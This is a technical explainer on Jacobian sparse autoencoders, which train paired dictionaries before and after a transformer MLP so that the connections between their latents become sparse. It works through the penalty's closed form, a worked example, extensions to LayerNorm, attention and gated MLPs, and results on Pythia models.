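# Training feature dictionaries for a sparse Jacobian: Jacobian sparse autoencoders and sparsely connected features

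## Why sparse activations can leave dense connections

The usual kind of language model, a transformer, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer takes this list as input and adds the result of its computation back to it. The model predicts the next token from the final list. Attention layers move information between tokens. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) sit between the attention layers and work on one token at a time. An MLP multiplies its input by a table of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (such as replacing negative values with zero), and multiplies the results by a second table of weights. The numbers at any one of these places, for one token, form an activation vector.

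The individual numbers in an activation vector seldom mean anything a person can name. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single unit in a small language model that responds to Korean text, English dialogue, web requests and academic citations. The paper proposes that this happens because the model represents more properties of text than it has numbers to store them in. Each property gets its own direction in the space of activation vectors, and the directions can overlap because only a few of the properties hold at once. On this account, an activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of a few directions from a very long list, and the interpreter's job is to recover the list.

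A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a list, or dictionary, from examples. Each entry is a latent, with an activation value on each token. The word "feature" is better kept for the property that a latent supposedly stands for, such as "this text is French", since a latent may track its supposed feature badly. For an activation vector x, the SAE computes

s = TopK(Ex + b), and then x̂ = Ds + c.

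The encoder E compares x with one direction per latent and gives each latent a score. TopK then keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used this rule in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* on models up to the size of GPT-4. The decoder D adds up the directions of the remaining latents, weighted by their values, to give the approximation x̂. Training adjusts E, D and the offsets b and c to reduce the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between x and x̂. Earlier SAEs had no fixed k and instead penalized total activation, which also shrinks the values of latents that should be active. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) take as typical a model with vectors of length 1,000 and a dictionary of 32,000 latents, and in their experiments they keep 32 latents active per token.

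The reconstruction error does not depend on what the model later does with x. Bricken and colleagues saw this as useful, because a latent's downstream effects had played no part in training and so could be used to check the latent. The same property is a drawback when we want to know how the latents at one place in the model produce the latents at the next.

### Measuring dependence with a Jacobian

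The Jacobian of a function is the table of derivatives that gives how much each output changes when each input is nudged. Take a function with two inputs and two outputs, y₁ = 3x₁ + 0.1x₂ and y₂ = x₂². At the point x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 its Jacobian is:

| | per unit of x₁ | per unit of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| change in y₁ | 3 | 0.1 |
| change in y₂ | 0 | 4 |

The zero is there because y₂ does not depend on x₁ at all, and the 0.1 reflects y₁'s weak dependence on x₂. The table holds only near the chosen point. At x₂ = 0, the lower right entry would also be zero, even though y₂ depends on x₂.

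Suppose we train one SAE on the input of an MLP and another on its output. Decoding the input latents, running the MLP and encoding the result gives a function from input latents to output latents. The Jacobian of this function shows which output latents depend on which input latents, and we call each such dependence a connection. By the chain rule, the entry for an active input latent and an active output latent is the dot product of two vectors. One is the input latent's decoder direction multiplied by the MLP's own Jacobian, and the other is the output latent's encoder direction. The entry is zero only if these two vectors are exactly perpendicular, which would be a coincidence because ordinary training fits each SAE separately to its own activations. The connections are therefore dense even though both sets of activations are sparse. With 32 active latents on each side, every token has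 1,024 possible connections, and in general all of them will be at least slightly different from zero.

Ordinary SAEs produce some sparsity of effect without being trained for it. Gao and colleagues switched off latents one at a time in layer 8 of GPT-2 small and measured how widely the change spread over the model's scores for possible next tokens, at that position and later ones. A latent affected the equivalent of 10 to 14% of these scores, while a raw channel of the residual stream affected 60%, close to the figure for a random vector. Yet SAEs with larger k, whose activations are *less* sparse, had latents with narrower effects. This trend reversed only at k = 512, when k was approaching the 768 dimensions of the stream itself. So sparse activations and sparse effects are different properties. This is indirect evidence about connections, because the experiment measured effects on output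 tokens and not on later latents.

Farnik and colleagues argue that reverse-engineering a model into something like readable source code requires both interpretable latents and few connections between them. They compare a Python function that takes 5 arguments with one that takes 32,000. Unlike the first, the second would be nearly impossible to reason about, even if every argument were clearly named.

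The comparison is a little loose. Only 32 of the 32,000 input latents are active on any single token, so someone explaining one prediction has only 32 inputs to consider. The larger number matters when the aim is to describe what an output latent does in general, because different tokens activate different inputs. Inputs can also differ enormously in influence, and a function of 32,000 inputs is not so hard to understand if five of them determine nearly all of its output. The argument therefore supports requiring that the influence on each latent be concentrated in a few connections, with the rest small enough to ignore safely. This concentration is necessary for understanding but not sufficient, since a function of five inputs is still unintelligible if the inputs themselves are.

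### Splitting and absorption

One known fault of SAEs adds connections that need not correspond to anything in the model. *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) argues that dictionaries trained separately at different layers split the same features inconsistently, and that the connections between the mismatched pieces are artefacts of SAE training.

Feature splitting is the tendency of one latent in a small dictionary to become several narrower latents in a larger one. When Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary of 512 latents, a single latent responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. With 4,096 latents, there were three: one mostly for letters within base64 strings, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that decode to readable text. Suppose the SAE before an MLP has the single broad latent, the SAE after it has the three narrow ones,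 and the MLP only passes on the fact that the text is base64. The graph will then have three connections where a matched pair of dictionaries would need one. The extra connections are not always spurious, because a split can follow a distinction that the model uses. When the digit latent was active, the model gave a lower probability to another digit coming next, which makes sense because the tokenizer would usually have merged two consecutive digits into one token.

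Feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's function, is harder to defend. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent in an SAE for Google's Gemma-2-2B that appeared to detect tokens starting with S. It was active on most such tokens but not on "short". A latent specific to the word "short" was active there instead, and it carried some of the "starts with S" direction along with its own. Switching that latent off had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, and the effect disappeared once the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from it.

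The pressure for sparse activations causes absorption. The token "short" starts with S, so a faithful dictionary needs two active latents to represent it, one for the word and one for the letter. A dictionary that folds the letter into the word latent needs only one and reconstructs the vector just as well. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy setting with four known features in a 50-dimensional space. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including TopK SAEs, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries.

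If absorption has happened in the dictionary before an MLP but not in the one after it, and the MLP copies both features through unchanged, the output latent for "starts with S" needs connections from the input latent for "starts with S", the input latent for "short", and every other word latent that has absorbed the letter. Without absorption in either dictionary, it would need only one connection. If the absorption is instead in the output dictionary, the "starts with S" output latent must be inactive whenever the input latent for "short" is active, which creates a purely inhibitory dependence that the model's own computation doesn't need. Making activations sparser will tend to worsen both problems. It is unclear how large a share of the connections between real dictionaries arises this way, and eliminating absorption would still leave the many weak entries that come from directions not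 being perpendicular.

### From circuits for one task to training for few connections

Earlier work left the dictionaries unchanged and searched the dense graph for the connections that matter to a particular behaviour. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did this in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, using SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small open model. To study subject-verb agreement, they compared prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and scored the model by the relative probability it gave to "is" and "are". They used gradients to estimate how far the score would move if each latent took its value from the other prompt, kept the latents whose effect passed a threshold, and did the same for the connections between them. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on the task, whereas explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons.

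These graphs are small because of the narrow task and the threshold as well as the latents. Their nodes also include error terms, which represent whatever the SAEs failed to reconstruct, and removing those in the residual stream badly disrupted the model. Fillingham and colleagues point to a circuit from this work in which several "plural nouns" latents at different layers interact densely, where better-matched dictionaries might have needed fewer latents. Farnik and colleagues object that such methods need a user to specify the task, and nobody can list every task that a language model performs. This objection is not quite fair to Marks and colleagues, who also grouped the model's behaviours automatically and produced circuits for thousands of them. Still, each circuit covers one behaviour, and the search does not make the dictionaries fit together.

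The newer aim is to build sparse connections into the units from the start, across all text. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives an early sketch of this idea. It describes a feature as both a representation of the input and an action on the output, and proposes training both to be sparse by adding a penalty on each latent's estimated contribution to the model's prediction loss. The team tried this briefly in a one-layer model and got features that looked about as good as the usual ones, but did not consider the trial conclusive.

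A month later, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a much fuller attempt, *The Local Interaction Basis*. They looked for new axes for each layer's activation vectors that would make features in neighbouring layers interact as little as possible. They assumed that there are no more features than dimensions, so their method rotates and rescales the space instead of adding a long dictionary. It first uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which activations vary most, and discards directions with almost no variance. Then, working backwards from the last layer, it computes the Jacobian from each layer to the next on many data points, stacks these Jacobians, and aligns the axes with the stack's singular vectors, which are the input directions on which a matrix acts independently. This choice gives the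 sparsest possible interactions for a single data point, but the researchers acknowledge that it is an educated guess for a whole dataset.

The researchers tested sparsity by deleting the weakest interactions until performance suffered, and compared the new basis with plain PCA. On small image classifiers, the new basis always needed fewer interactions than PCA, and about 25 between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points. It also isolated one direction that separated animals from vehicles, and setting this direction to its correct value for each image raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. In five small transformers trained on addition modulo 113, the new basis beat PCA across the attention layer in all five, but across the MLP in only three.

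The method did not achieve its purpose on language models. In GPT-2 small, Bushnaq and colleagues could delete 80 to 95% of interactions in either basis before the loss rose by 0.1, which they call a relatively large increase. The new basis had a slight and noisy advantage in most MLP layers and some early attention layers. Its first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but a random selection of the others made little sense, and PCA directions were about as easy to interpret. The gains in sparsity were more consistent in TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model, but the researchers judged that even gains of that size in GPT-2 small would not have been enough for their goals. They suspected that their assumption about the number of features was wrong, and hoped to extend the approach to dictionaries with more features than dimensions. This diagnosis seems reasonable, though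 the experiment cannot distinguish a wrong assumption about the number of features from a wrong guess about which axes make interactions sparse.

Several groups have since trained larger dictionaries in ways that take the relations between features into account. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced the MLP with a transcoder, which is wider and sparsely active. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) penalizes interactions in crosscoders, which are dictionaries shared across layers. Under a heavy penalty, deleting the dominant feature had eight times the impact of deleting the second largest. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, train the sparse features at each layer to predict those at the next. Farnik and colleagues perhaps addressed the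 problem described here most directly, by keeping an ordinary TopK SAE on each side of the MLP and adding a penalty on the Jacobian between the two sets of latents.

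## The Jacobian penalty and how it is computed

A Jacobian SAE (JSAE) is such a pair of SAEs, one for the vector x that enters an MLP and one for the vector y that leaves it. Farnik and colleagues connect the two through the latent-to-latent map f_s, which takes a token's input latents and returns output latents in four steps:

1. TopK keeps the k largest input latents and sets the others to zero.
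2. The input SAE's decoder turns the latents into x̂, an approximation of the MLP's input.
3. The MLP, whose weights stay fixed throughout, computes its output from x̂.
4. The output SAE's encoder, which ends in a TopK of its own, turns this output into output latents.

The first step changes only the derivatives, because the input latents have already passed through a TopK in the input SAE's encoder.

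Write J for the Jacobian of f_s, so that J_ij is the derivative of output latent i with respect to input latent j. The training loss for one token is

L = MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σᵢⱼ |J_ij|.

The first two terms are the mean squared reconstruction errors of the two SAEs. The third adds up the absolute values of all the Jacobian's entries, and the Jacobian coefficient λ sets the weight of this sum relative to reconstruction. TopK guarantees sparse activations, so the loss doesn't need a term for them. With λ = 0, the loss reduces to the losses of two independent, ordinary SAEs.

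At most k² entries can be nonzero on any token, so dividing by k² makes the penalty λ times the average size of a possible connection. A given λ then means roughly the same thing for different k. Coefficients from papers that don't divide by k² need to be converted before they can be compared. Fillingham and colleagues omit the division and try values of λ from 0.001 to 0.01. If they used k = 10 for these runs, as they did for other SAEs in the same paper, their range corresponds to 0.1 to 1 in the formula above. This is close to the values of 0.5 and 1 that Farnik and colleagues chose, although the two groups may also scale their reconstruction errors differently.

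The penalty sums the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries. Counting the non-zero entries would measure sparsity more directly, but the count stays the same when the weights change slightly, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The sum of absolute values does, and it favours a few strong connections over many weak ones. For example, two connections of strength 1 and 0 have about the same sum of squares as two of strength 0.7, but their absolute values add up to 1 instead of 1.4.

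The sum also falls if every entry simply shrinks, and an SAE can easily shrink entries without changing its reconstruction. If an input latent's decoder direction becomes half as long and its activation doubles, the reconstruction stays the same, but every derivative with respect to that latent is halved. Farnik and colleagues rescale all decoder directions to length 1 after each training step, a common practice with SAEs that also prevents this. The encoder directions have no fixed length, so the output SAE can still lower the penalty by shortening them. However, its latents then take smaller values, and the reconstruction error rises because the decoder directions can't lengthen to compensate. The penalty therefore still puts some pressure on connections to become smaller, in addition to the intended pressure to have fewer of them.

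Other penalties reduce this pressure. In the post that announced the method, *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik reports trying about a dozen and liking SCAD (smoothly clipped absolute deviation), which seemed to give a slightly better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. SCAD levels off for large entries, so strengthening an already strong connection doesn't increase the penalty. The paper uses absolute values for simplicity.

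### From a trillion entries to a thousand

For a training batch of 1,000 tokens and dictionaries of 32,000 latents on each side, the full Jacobians have 1,000 × 32,000 × 32,000 entries, or about a trillion. Storing them at four bytes each would take about four terabytes at every training step.

Most of these entries are zero or can be made zero. An output latent outside the top k has the value zero, and a small enough change to the input leaves it outside the top k, so its derivatives are all zero. The extra TopK is needed on the input side because the decoder can take any latent values. Without it, raising an inactive input latent from 0 to 0.01 would add a little of its direction to x̂ and change the MLP's output. Each of the 32 active output latents would then have a derivative with respect to all 32,000 input latents, or about a million entries per token.

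With the extra TopK in place, the latent nudged to 0.01 is not among the 32 largest, so TopK resets it to zero before it reaches the decoder. The nudge has no effect, and the derivative is zero. This leaves only the 1,024 entries per token between active latents, which are a millionth of the original number and take up about four megabytes for the batch. The extra TopK doesn't change the latents' values, because applying TopK again to a list with only 32 non-zero numbers returns the same list.

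Farnik and colleagues justify the convention by arguing that the input SAE could never produce a list with 33 active latents, so the effect of such a list on the MLP is of no interest. This seems fair, but it narrows what counts as a connection, because on each token the penalty covers only influences between latents that are both active. In the earlier case of absorption, an input latent for the word "short" has to keep the output latent for "starts with S" switched off. On every token where this happens, the output latent is inactive, so the corresponding entry is zero and the dependence adds nothing to the penalty, however strong it is. Partial inhibition, which lowers an output latent but leaves it in the top k, produces a negative entry and does add to the penalty.

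TopK also gives every token a Jacobian of the same size. With other activation functions, the number of active latents would vary between tokens, and so would the size of the Jacobian. Farnik's post describes this as manageable but awkward, since one would have to pad the smaller Jacobians and decide how to distribute the sparsity penalty between tokens with many active latents and tokens with few. The paper lists the reliance on TopK among its limitations, because TopK SAEs sometimes learn latents that are active on a large share of all tokens.

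### The closed form

The next step is to compute the values of the entries that can be non-zero. Standard machine-learning software computes derivatives by working backwards through a calculation. Each backward pass gives the derivatives of a single output, so the whole table would take k passes. Farnik and colleagues instead derive a formula by hand.

The MLPs in question have the form used in GPT-2:

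z = W₁x + b₁, and then y = W₂φ(z) + b₂.

The numbers in z are the inputs to the MLP's neurons, and the nonlinear function φ acts on each of them separately. A small change in an active input latent j moves x̂ along the latent's decoder direction, column j of the decoder matrix D_x. Multiplying the change in x̂ by W₁ gives the change in each neuron's input. Multiplying that by the neuron's slope φ′(z), the derivative of φ at its current input, gives the change in the neuron's output. Multiplying the output changes by W₂ gives the change in y, and the dot product of that change with row i of the output encoder E_y gives the change in output latent i. The offsets drop out because adding a constant does not affect a derivative, but b₁ still helps determine the slopes.

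Now keep only the k active rows of E_y and the k active columns of D_x, and collect the steps into one product:

J = (E_y W₂) · diag(φ′(z)) · (W₁ D_x).

If the MLP has h neurons, the left factor has k rows and h columns, and the right factor has h rows and k columns. The middle factor is a diagonal matrix of the neurons' slopes, so multiplying by it only rescales the rows of the right factor. Computing J therefore takes three full matrix multiplications, one inside each bracket and one to combine the results. J is an ordinary expression in the weights of the two SAEs, so the usual training software can differentiate the penalty like any other term in the loss.

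Calling the left factor A and the right factor B, a single entry is

J_ij = Σ_ℓ A_iℓ φ′(z_ℓ) B_ℓj,

which is a sum over neurons. B_ℓj is how strongly input latent j drives neuron ℓ, φ′(z_ℓ) is how responsive the neuron is on this token, and A_iℓ is how strongly the neuron feeds output latent i.

The two bracketed products depend on the token only through the choice of rows and columns, so a program can compute them for the complete dictionaries once per training step and look up the parts it needs. For each token, it then only has to do the multiplication that combines them. In Pythia-70m, whose MLPs have 2,048 neurons, this takes 32 × 2,048 × 32, or about two million, scalar multiplications.

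### A worked example

Let k = 2, and let the MLP have two neurons with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The slope of a ReLU neuron is 1 when its input is positive (the neuron is on) and 0 when its input is negative (the neuron is off). Suppose that the two factors are

A = [[1, 0.5], [0, 1]] and B = [[0.8, 0], [0.3, 1]],

where each inner bracket is a row. Input latent 1 drives neuron 1 with strength 0.8 and neuron 2 with strength 0.3, while input latent 2 drives only neuron 2. Output latent 1 reads from both neurons, and output latent 2 only from neuron 2.

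When both neurons are on, the diagonal matrix is the identity, so J = AB. The entry from input latent 1 to output latent 1 is 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.95, where each neuron contributes one term. On a token where the same latents are active but neuron 2 is off, neuron 2 contributes nothing to any entry of J.

| Connection | Both neurons on | Neuron 2 off |
|---|---|---|
| input latent 1 → output latent 1 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
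| input latent 2 → output latent 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| input latent 1 → output latent 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| input latent 2 → output latent 2 | 1 | 0 |
| sum of absolute values | 2.75 | 0.8 |
| penalty before multiplying by λ | 0.6875 | 0.2 |

The last row is the sum divided by k² = 4. The weights and active latents are the same for both tokens, but the first token has four connections and the second has one. A connection in a JSAE is therefore specific to a token, so a general description of how two latents relate has to summarize many tokens.

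Pythia models use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, whose slope is one half at an input of zero. If neuron 2's input were zero, its contributions would be half as large, the Jacobian would be [[0.875, 0.25], [0.15, 0.5]], and the penalty before λ would be about 0.44. With GELU, Jacobian entries are almost never exactly zero, so every measurement of a JSAE's sparsity needs a threshold below which an entry counts as negligible.

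Contributions from different neurons can also cancel in the sum. If the 0.5 in A were changed to about −2.67, the two contributions to the first entry would be 0.8 and −0.8. The entry would then be zero with both neurons on, but would return to 0.8 when neuron 2 switched off. So a small entry can mean that an input latent has no route to an output latent, or that it has several routes whose effects cancel on this token. The penalty is equally low in both cases. Since the MLP's weights are fixed, training can lower the penalty only by changing the latents, and it may well produce latents whose effects cancel across many neurons.

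### Training the pair

Farnik and colleagues first trained the two SAEs in the obvious way, running the MLP on the input SAE's reconstruction and training the output SAE on the result, but they found training unstable. Whenever the input SAE changed, the output SAE's training data changed too. Early in training, the input SAE's reconstructions were meaningless, so the output SAE had nothing useful to learn from, which in turn disrupted the input SAE through the Jacobian penalty.

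Farnik and colleagues therefore run the MLP on the true vector x and train the output SAE on the true output y = f(x). Both SAEs now learn from activations that occur in the model, which they also consider more faithful to it. In their appendix, they write the output latents here as e_y(x), the output encoder applied to the MLP's *input*. This appears to be a misprint for e_y(y), since they define the output encoder elsewhere as acting on y.

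This creates a small mismatch, because f_s is defined by running the MLP on x̂, while the output latents in training come from running it on x. The part of x that the input SAE fails to reconstruct therefore affects the output latents, but no entry of the Jacobian represents it. The derivation also evaluates the neurons' slopes at their inputs under x̂, but since the MLP is already running on x, it would be natural to take the slopes from that run. The slopes would then not depend on either SAE, and the penalty would act directly only on the weights of the input decoder and the output encoder. The penalty would affect the input encoder, which decides which latents are active, only indirectly, as the encoder adapts to a changed decoder.

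The experiments use three Pythia models, with roughly 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each pair of SAEs trains on 300 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, excluding its copyrighted books. The dictionaries have 32 or 64 times as many latents as the activation vector has dimensions. The learning rate peaks at 0.0005. The Jacobian coefficient rises from zero to its full value over the first 5% of training, presumably so that the SAEs can learn usable latents before the penalty starts to rearrange them.

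The paper gives the batch size as 4,096 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, which would mislead anyone trying to reproduce the training. At that size, training on 300 million tokens would take only 36 steps, too few for a warm-up that lasts 1% of the run. A batch of 4,096 tokens, which gives about 73,000 steps, seems much more likely.

To measure the added training time, Farnik and colleagues trained ten JSAE pairs and ten ordinary SAEs on Pythia-70m for 100 million tokens, using a single RTX 3090. A pair took 72 minutes on average and an ordinary SAE took 33, with very little variation between runs. Two ordinary SAEs would take 66 minutes, so the penalty seems to add only about 9% to training time. The true overhead may be somewhat larger, because training a pair together can save time by running the language model once for both SAEs. Even so, the overhead is modest for a calculation that looked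 impossible at first, at least on the smallest of the three models.

### Extending the map to the residual stream

The closed form relies on φ acting on each neuron separately and on the MLP processing each token separately. It also covers only the MLP itself. The input SAE sits after normalization and directly before W₁, and the output SAE sits directly after W₂, before the model adds the result back to the residual stream. Connecting several layers into one graph would require accounting for the steps between MLPs, including normalization and the residual addition.

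Fillingham and colleagues worked out the Jacobian for a longer stretch, from the residual stream before an MLP to the residual stream after it. This block computes

g(x) = x + MLP(h(x)),

where h is the normalization and the first x is the skip connection, which carries the old contents of the stream past the MLP. If h acts on each number separately, its derivative is another diagonal matrix, and the Jacobian becomes

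J = E_y (I + W₂ diag(φ′(z)) W₁ diag(h′(x))) D_x,

again with only the active rows of E_y and columns of D_x. The I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Multiplied out, it gives the term E_y D_x, whose entries are dot products between output encoder directions and input decoder directions.

With this extra term, the penalty counts a feature that merely passes through as a full connection. Suppose both dictionaries contain a latent for French text and the MLP does nothing with it. The skip connection copies the feature across, so the entry between the two latents is about 1. If most features pass through, training cannot bring the penalty below a high minimum without worsening the reconstruction. But the penalty now also discourages dictionaries that split the same feature differently.

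LayerNorm, the usual normalization in GPT-2-style models, subtracts the mean of the whole vector and divides by its standard deviation, so every output depends on every input. Fillingham and colleagues replaced it with DynamicTanh, which acts on each number separately, computing γ tanh(αx) + β with learned values of α, β and γ. They then fine-tuned their test model, a 216,000-parameter transformer trained on Shakespeare, to work with the replacement. However, the paper's JSAE results cover only the bare MLP, without the skip connection or normalization, and according to its abstract, JSAEs could not train effectively across whole transformer blocks.

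They chose the replacement to save memory. For a sequence of s tokens with vectors of length d, the complete derivative table of an arbitrary component has s²d² entries, but many components need far fewer. The table below shows their estimates for GPT-2 small (s = 1,024, d = 768) beside the figures calculated from s and d at four bytes per entry.

| Component | Entries needed | Memory given by Fillingham and colleagues | Memory at four bytes per entry |
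|---|---|---|---|
| fixed scaling and shift | d | 4 kB | 3 kB |
| matrix multiplication | d² | 4 MB | 2.4 MB |
| GELU or DynamicTanh | sd | 3 MB | 3.1 MB |
| LayerNorm | sd² | 768 MB | 2.4 GB |
| self-attention | s²d² | 2.25 TB | 2.5 TB |

The two figures for self-attention agree, because 2.5 trillion bytes are 2.25 terabytes in binary units. The LayerNorm figure seems wrong, and the correct value is about three times higher.

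But nobody needs to store the full table for LayerNorm, any more than Farnik and colleagues needed the full table for the MLP. The penalty requires only the effect of LayerNorm on the k active decoder directions. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) writes out LayerNorm's derivative, and it has a simple structure. Applied to a vector v, it gives

γ ⊙ [v − mean(v) − c(x − μ)] / √(σ² + ε), with c = (x − μ)·v / (d(σ² + ε)).

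Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the numbers in x, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. The derivative removes the mean of v, removes (almost exactly) the part of v that points along the centred x, and rescales what is left. Applying it to 32 decoder directions produces 32 × 768 numbers per token, or about 100 megabytes for all 1,024 tokens, without forming the larger table.

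LayerNorm may even require less computation than its replacement. DynamicTanh puts a different slope at each of the 768 positions between W₁ and D_x, and these slopes change with every token, so the program can no longer compute the right-hand product once per training step and look it up. LayerNorm's scaling by γ is the same for all tokens, and the two subtractions are small corrections that a program could add afterwards. In principle, then, the model could keep LayerNorm. A JSAE might still not train well across it, since the trouble that Fillingham and colleagues had with whole blocks suggests that memory was not the only obstacle.

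The penalty is harder to compute for attention layers because they move information between tokens. In a GPT-style model, each position can draw on itself and all earlier positions, which makes 524,800 pairs of positions in a sequence of 1,024 tokens. With k = 32, each pair has 1,024 possible connections, so a single attention layer has about 540 million entries per sequence, compared with about one million for an MLP. TopK shrinks the table from terabytes to about two gigabytes, but that is still a heavy load for every sequence at every training step. The formula is also more complicated, because an input latent can change both what a position passes on and how much other positions attend to it. The second effect runs through the softmax function, which makes the attention weights at each position add up to one, so raising one weight lowers the others. A practical version would probably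 have to sample pairs of positions or treat the attention weights as constants, though the latter would leave out the second effect.

### Gated MLPs

The restriction that matters most in practice concerns the MLP itself. GPT-2-style MLPs have become uncommon. *Prox* (2026), a paper on making MLPs faster, describes gated units as having largely replaced them, and names Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral as examples. A gated MLP computes two numbers per neuron and multiplies them:

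g = W_gate x, u = W_up x, and then y = W_down(σ(g) ⊙ u),

where σ is a smooth nonlinear function, usually one called SiLU. A change in x affects both g and u, so the product rule gives two terms:

J = E_y W_down [diag(σ′(g) ⊙ u) W_gate + diag(σ(g)) W_up] D_x.

The first term is the effect through the gate, and the second is the effect through the value the gate multiplies. Both middle matrices are still diagonal, so the shortcut still works. A program would compute E_y W_down, W_gate D_x and W_up D_x, rescale the rows of the last two, add them, and multiply E_y W_down by the sum. This takes four matrix multiplications instead of three. Farnik and colleagues expected the extension to be fairly easy, and they were right about the algebra.

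The Jacobian's entries would be harder to interpret for gated neurons, however. A ReLU neuron that stays on has a constant slope, so the effects of its input latents add up. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) describes strongly active gated neurons as approximately bilinear, meaning that their output is roughly a product of two linear functions of the input, g and u. Suppose that one input latent, with value 1, sets g to 1, and another, with value 2, sets u to 2, so the neuron's output is g × u = 2. The derivative is 2 for the first latent and 1 for the second. Removing either latent alone lowers the output by 2, as its derivative predicts. The derivatives predict that removing both would lower it by 4, but it falls by only 2, to zero. The Jacobian's two entries would describe each connection correctly but would not show that the two latents work only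 in combination.

Choosing λ is a further complication. *Chaos in reason* (2026) differentiates the same kind of gated MLP to measure how much each layer stretches small changes in its input, and finds that the stretching increases towards the final layers. Because the penalty depends on the absolute size of the Jacobian's entries, a single λ would probably penalize those layers more heavily than earlier ones. This problem is not unique to gated models. Farnik and colleagues also suspected that their settings needed tuning layer by layer, and Fillingham and colleagues tuned λ separately for each layer.

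As of late 2026, no JSAE appears to have been published for a gated MLP or an attention layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski use the Jacobian of gated MLPs to check how closely transcoders match the original layer, not to train dictionaries. In a comment under Farnik's post (preserved in *All of Jacob Dunefsky's Comments + Replies*), Jacob Dunefsky, who co-wrote the paper on transcoders, pointed to evidence that transcoders perform worse on gated models. Dunefsky wondered whether the greater flexibility of gated functions might prevent both transcoders and JSAEs from finding sparse mappings. If JSAEs had the same difficulty, Dunefsky would take it as a sign that there is something odd about the gated functions themselves.

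## How much sparser the Jacobian becomes and what it costs

Farnik and colleagues make their main comparison at layer 15 of Pythia-410m, which has 24 layers. They ran a JSAE pair and a pair of ordinary SAEs on 10 million tokens from C4, a collection of web text, and computed the Jacobian on each token. The SAEs had been trained on a different dataset, the Pile. With k = 32, each token has 1,024 possible connections, so each pair produced about 10 billion Jacobian entries.

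The penalty shrinks entries but never to exactly zero, so counting non-zero entries would give roughly 1,024 per token for both pairs. Farnik and colleagues instead measured the share of the 1,024 entries whose absolute value exceeded each of several small thresholds. This share was much lower for the JSAEs, and the same pattern appeared at layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 7 of Pythia-160m.

Their summary statistics for JSAEs show roughly how small the entries are. For each pair of latents that were ever active together, they averaged the absolute value of the entry over 10,000 web documents. The table shows how these averages vary across pairs.

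| Model and layer | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, layer 3 | 0.0087 | 0.0133 | 0.0147 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 7 | 0.0045 | 0.0072 | 0.0080 | 1.6 |
| Pythia-410m, layer 15 | 0.0007 | 0.0019 | 0.0035 | 2.8 |

One of the strongest connections in Pythia-410m is about 0.4, nearly 600 times the median. But the table weights rare and common pairs equally, and the median pair in that model was active together only six times.

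The table also shows why threshold counts from different models are hard to compare. Farnik and colleagues often use a threshold of 0.01. The median pair's entry is just below this threshold in Pythia-70m and about fifteen times smaller than it in Pythia-410m. Counting entries above 0.01 would therefore make Pythia-410m look much sparser, even if influence were spread just as evenly in both models.

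### The cost in reconstruction

A sparse Jacobian is of little use if the latents no longer describe the activations, so Farnik and colleagues measured explained variance, the share of the variation in the activation vectors that an SAE reproduces. To measure the damage to the model's predictions, they also replaced the real activations with an SAE's reconstruction and compared the resulting rise in prediction loss with the rise from setting the activations to zero.

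The researchers trained JSAEs with a range of values for the Jacobian coefficient λ. When λ was small, both SAEs performed about as well as ordinary ones. Over a range of larger values, the Jacobian became far sparser while predictions got only slightly worse. The best trade-off was near λ = 0.5 for Pythia-410m and near λ = 1 for Pythia-70m. Above λ = 1, all the quality measures declined in the Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m layers they examined.

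Almost all of this damage occurred in the output SAE. The trade-off plot makes the damage look smaller because it averages the two SAEs' prediction scores. If the output SAE's score gets worse by 10 points and the input SAE's score stays the same, the average gets worse by only 5. For interpreting the output latents, the output SAE's own score is more informative, and the paper plots it separately for the two smaller models.

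Farnik and colleagues leave the cause of this asymmetry to future work. Part of it may be that the output SAE can lower the penalty by shrinking its latents, as described in the previous section. Suppose it scales down its encoder so that all its latents become smaller by a fraction s. If the reconstruction had the best overall scale before, its error rises by Vs², where V is the mean squared size of the reconstruction, leaving out the constant offset. Meanwhile the penalty falls from λP to λP(1 − s), where P is the average absolute size of an entry. The sum of the two,

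Vs² + λP(1 − s),

is lowest at s = λP/(2V). Some shrinkage therefore always pays, because for small s the cost grows with the square of s while the saving grows in proportion to s. The input SAE cannot do the same, since its effect on the Jacobian runs through decoder directions of fixed length. It would be easy to check how much this matters by multiplying the output latents by a constant after training and seeing how much of the lost quality returns.

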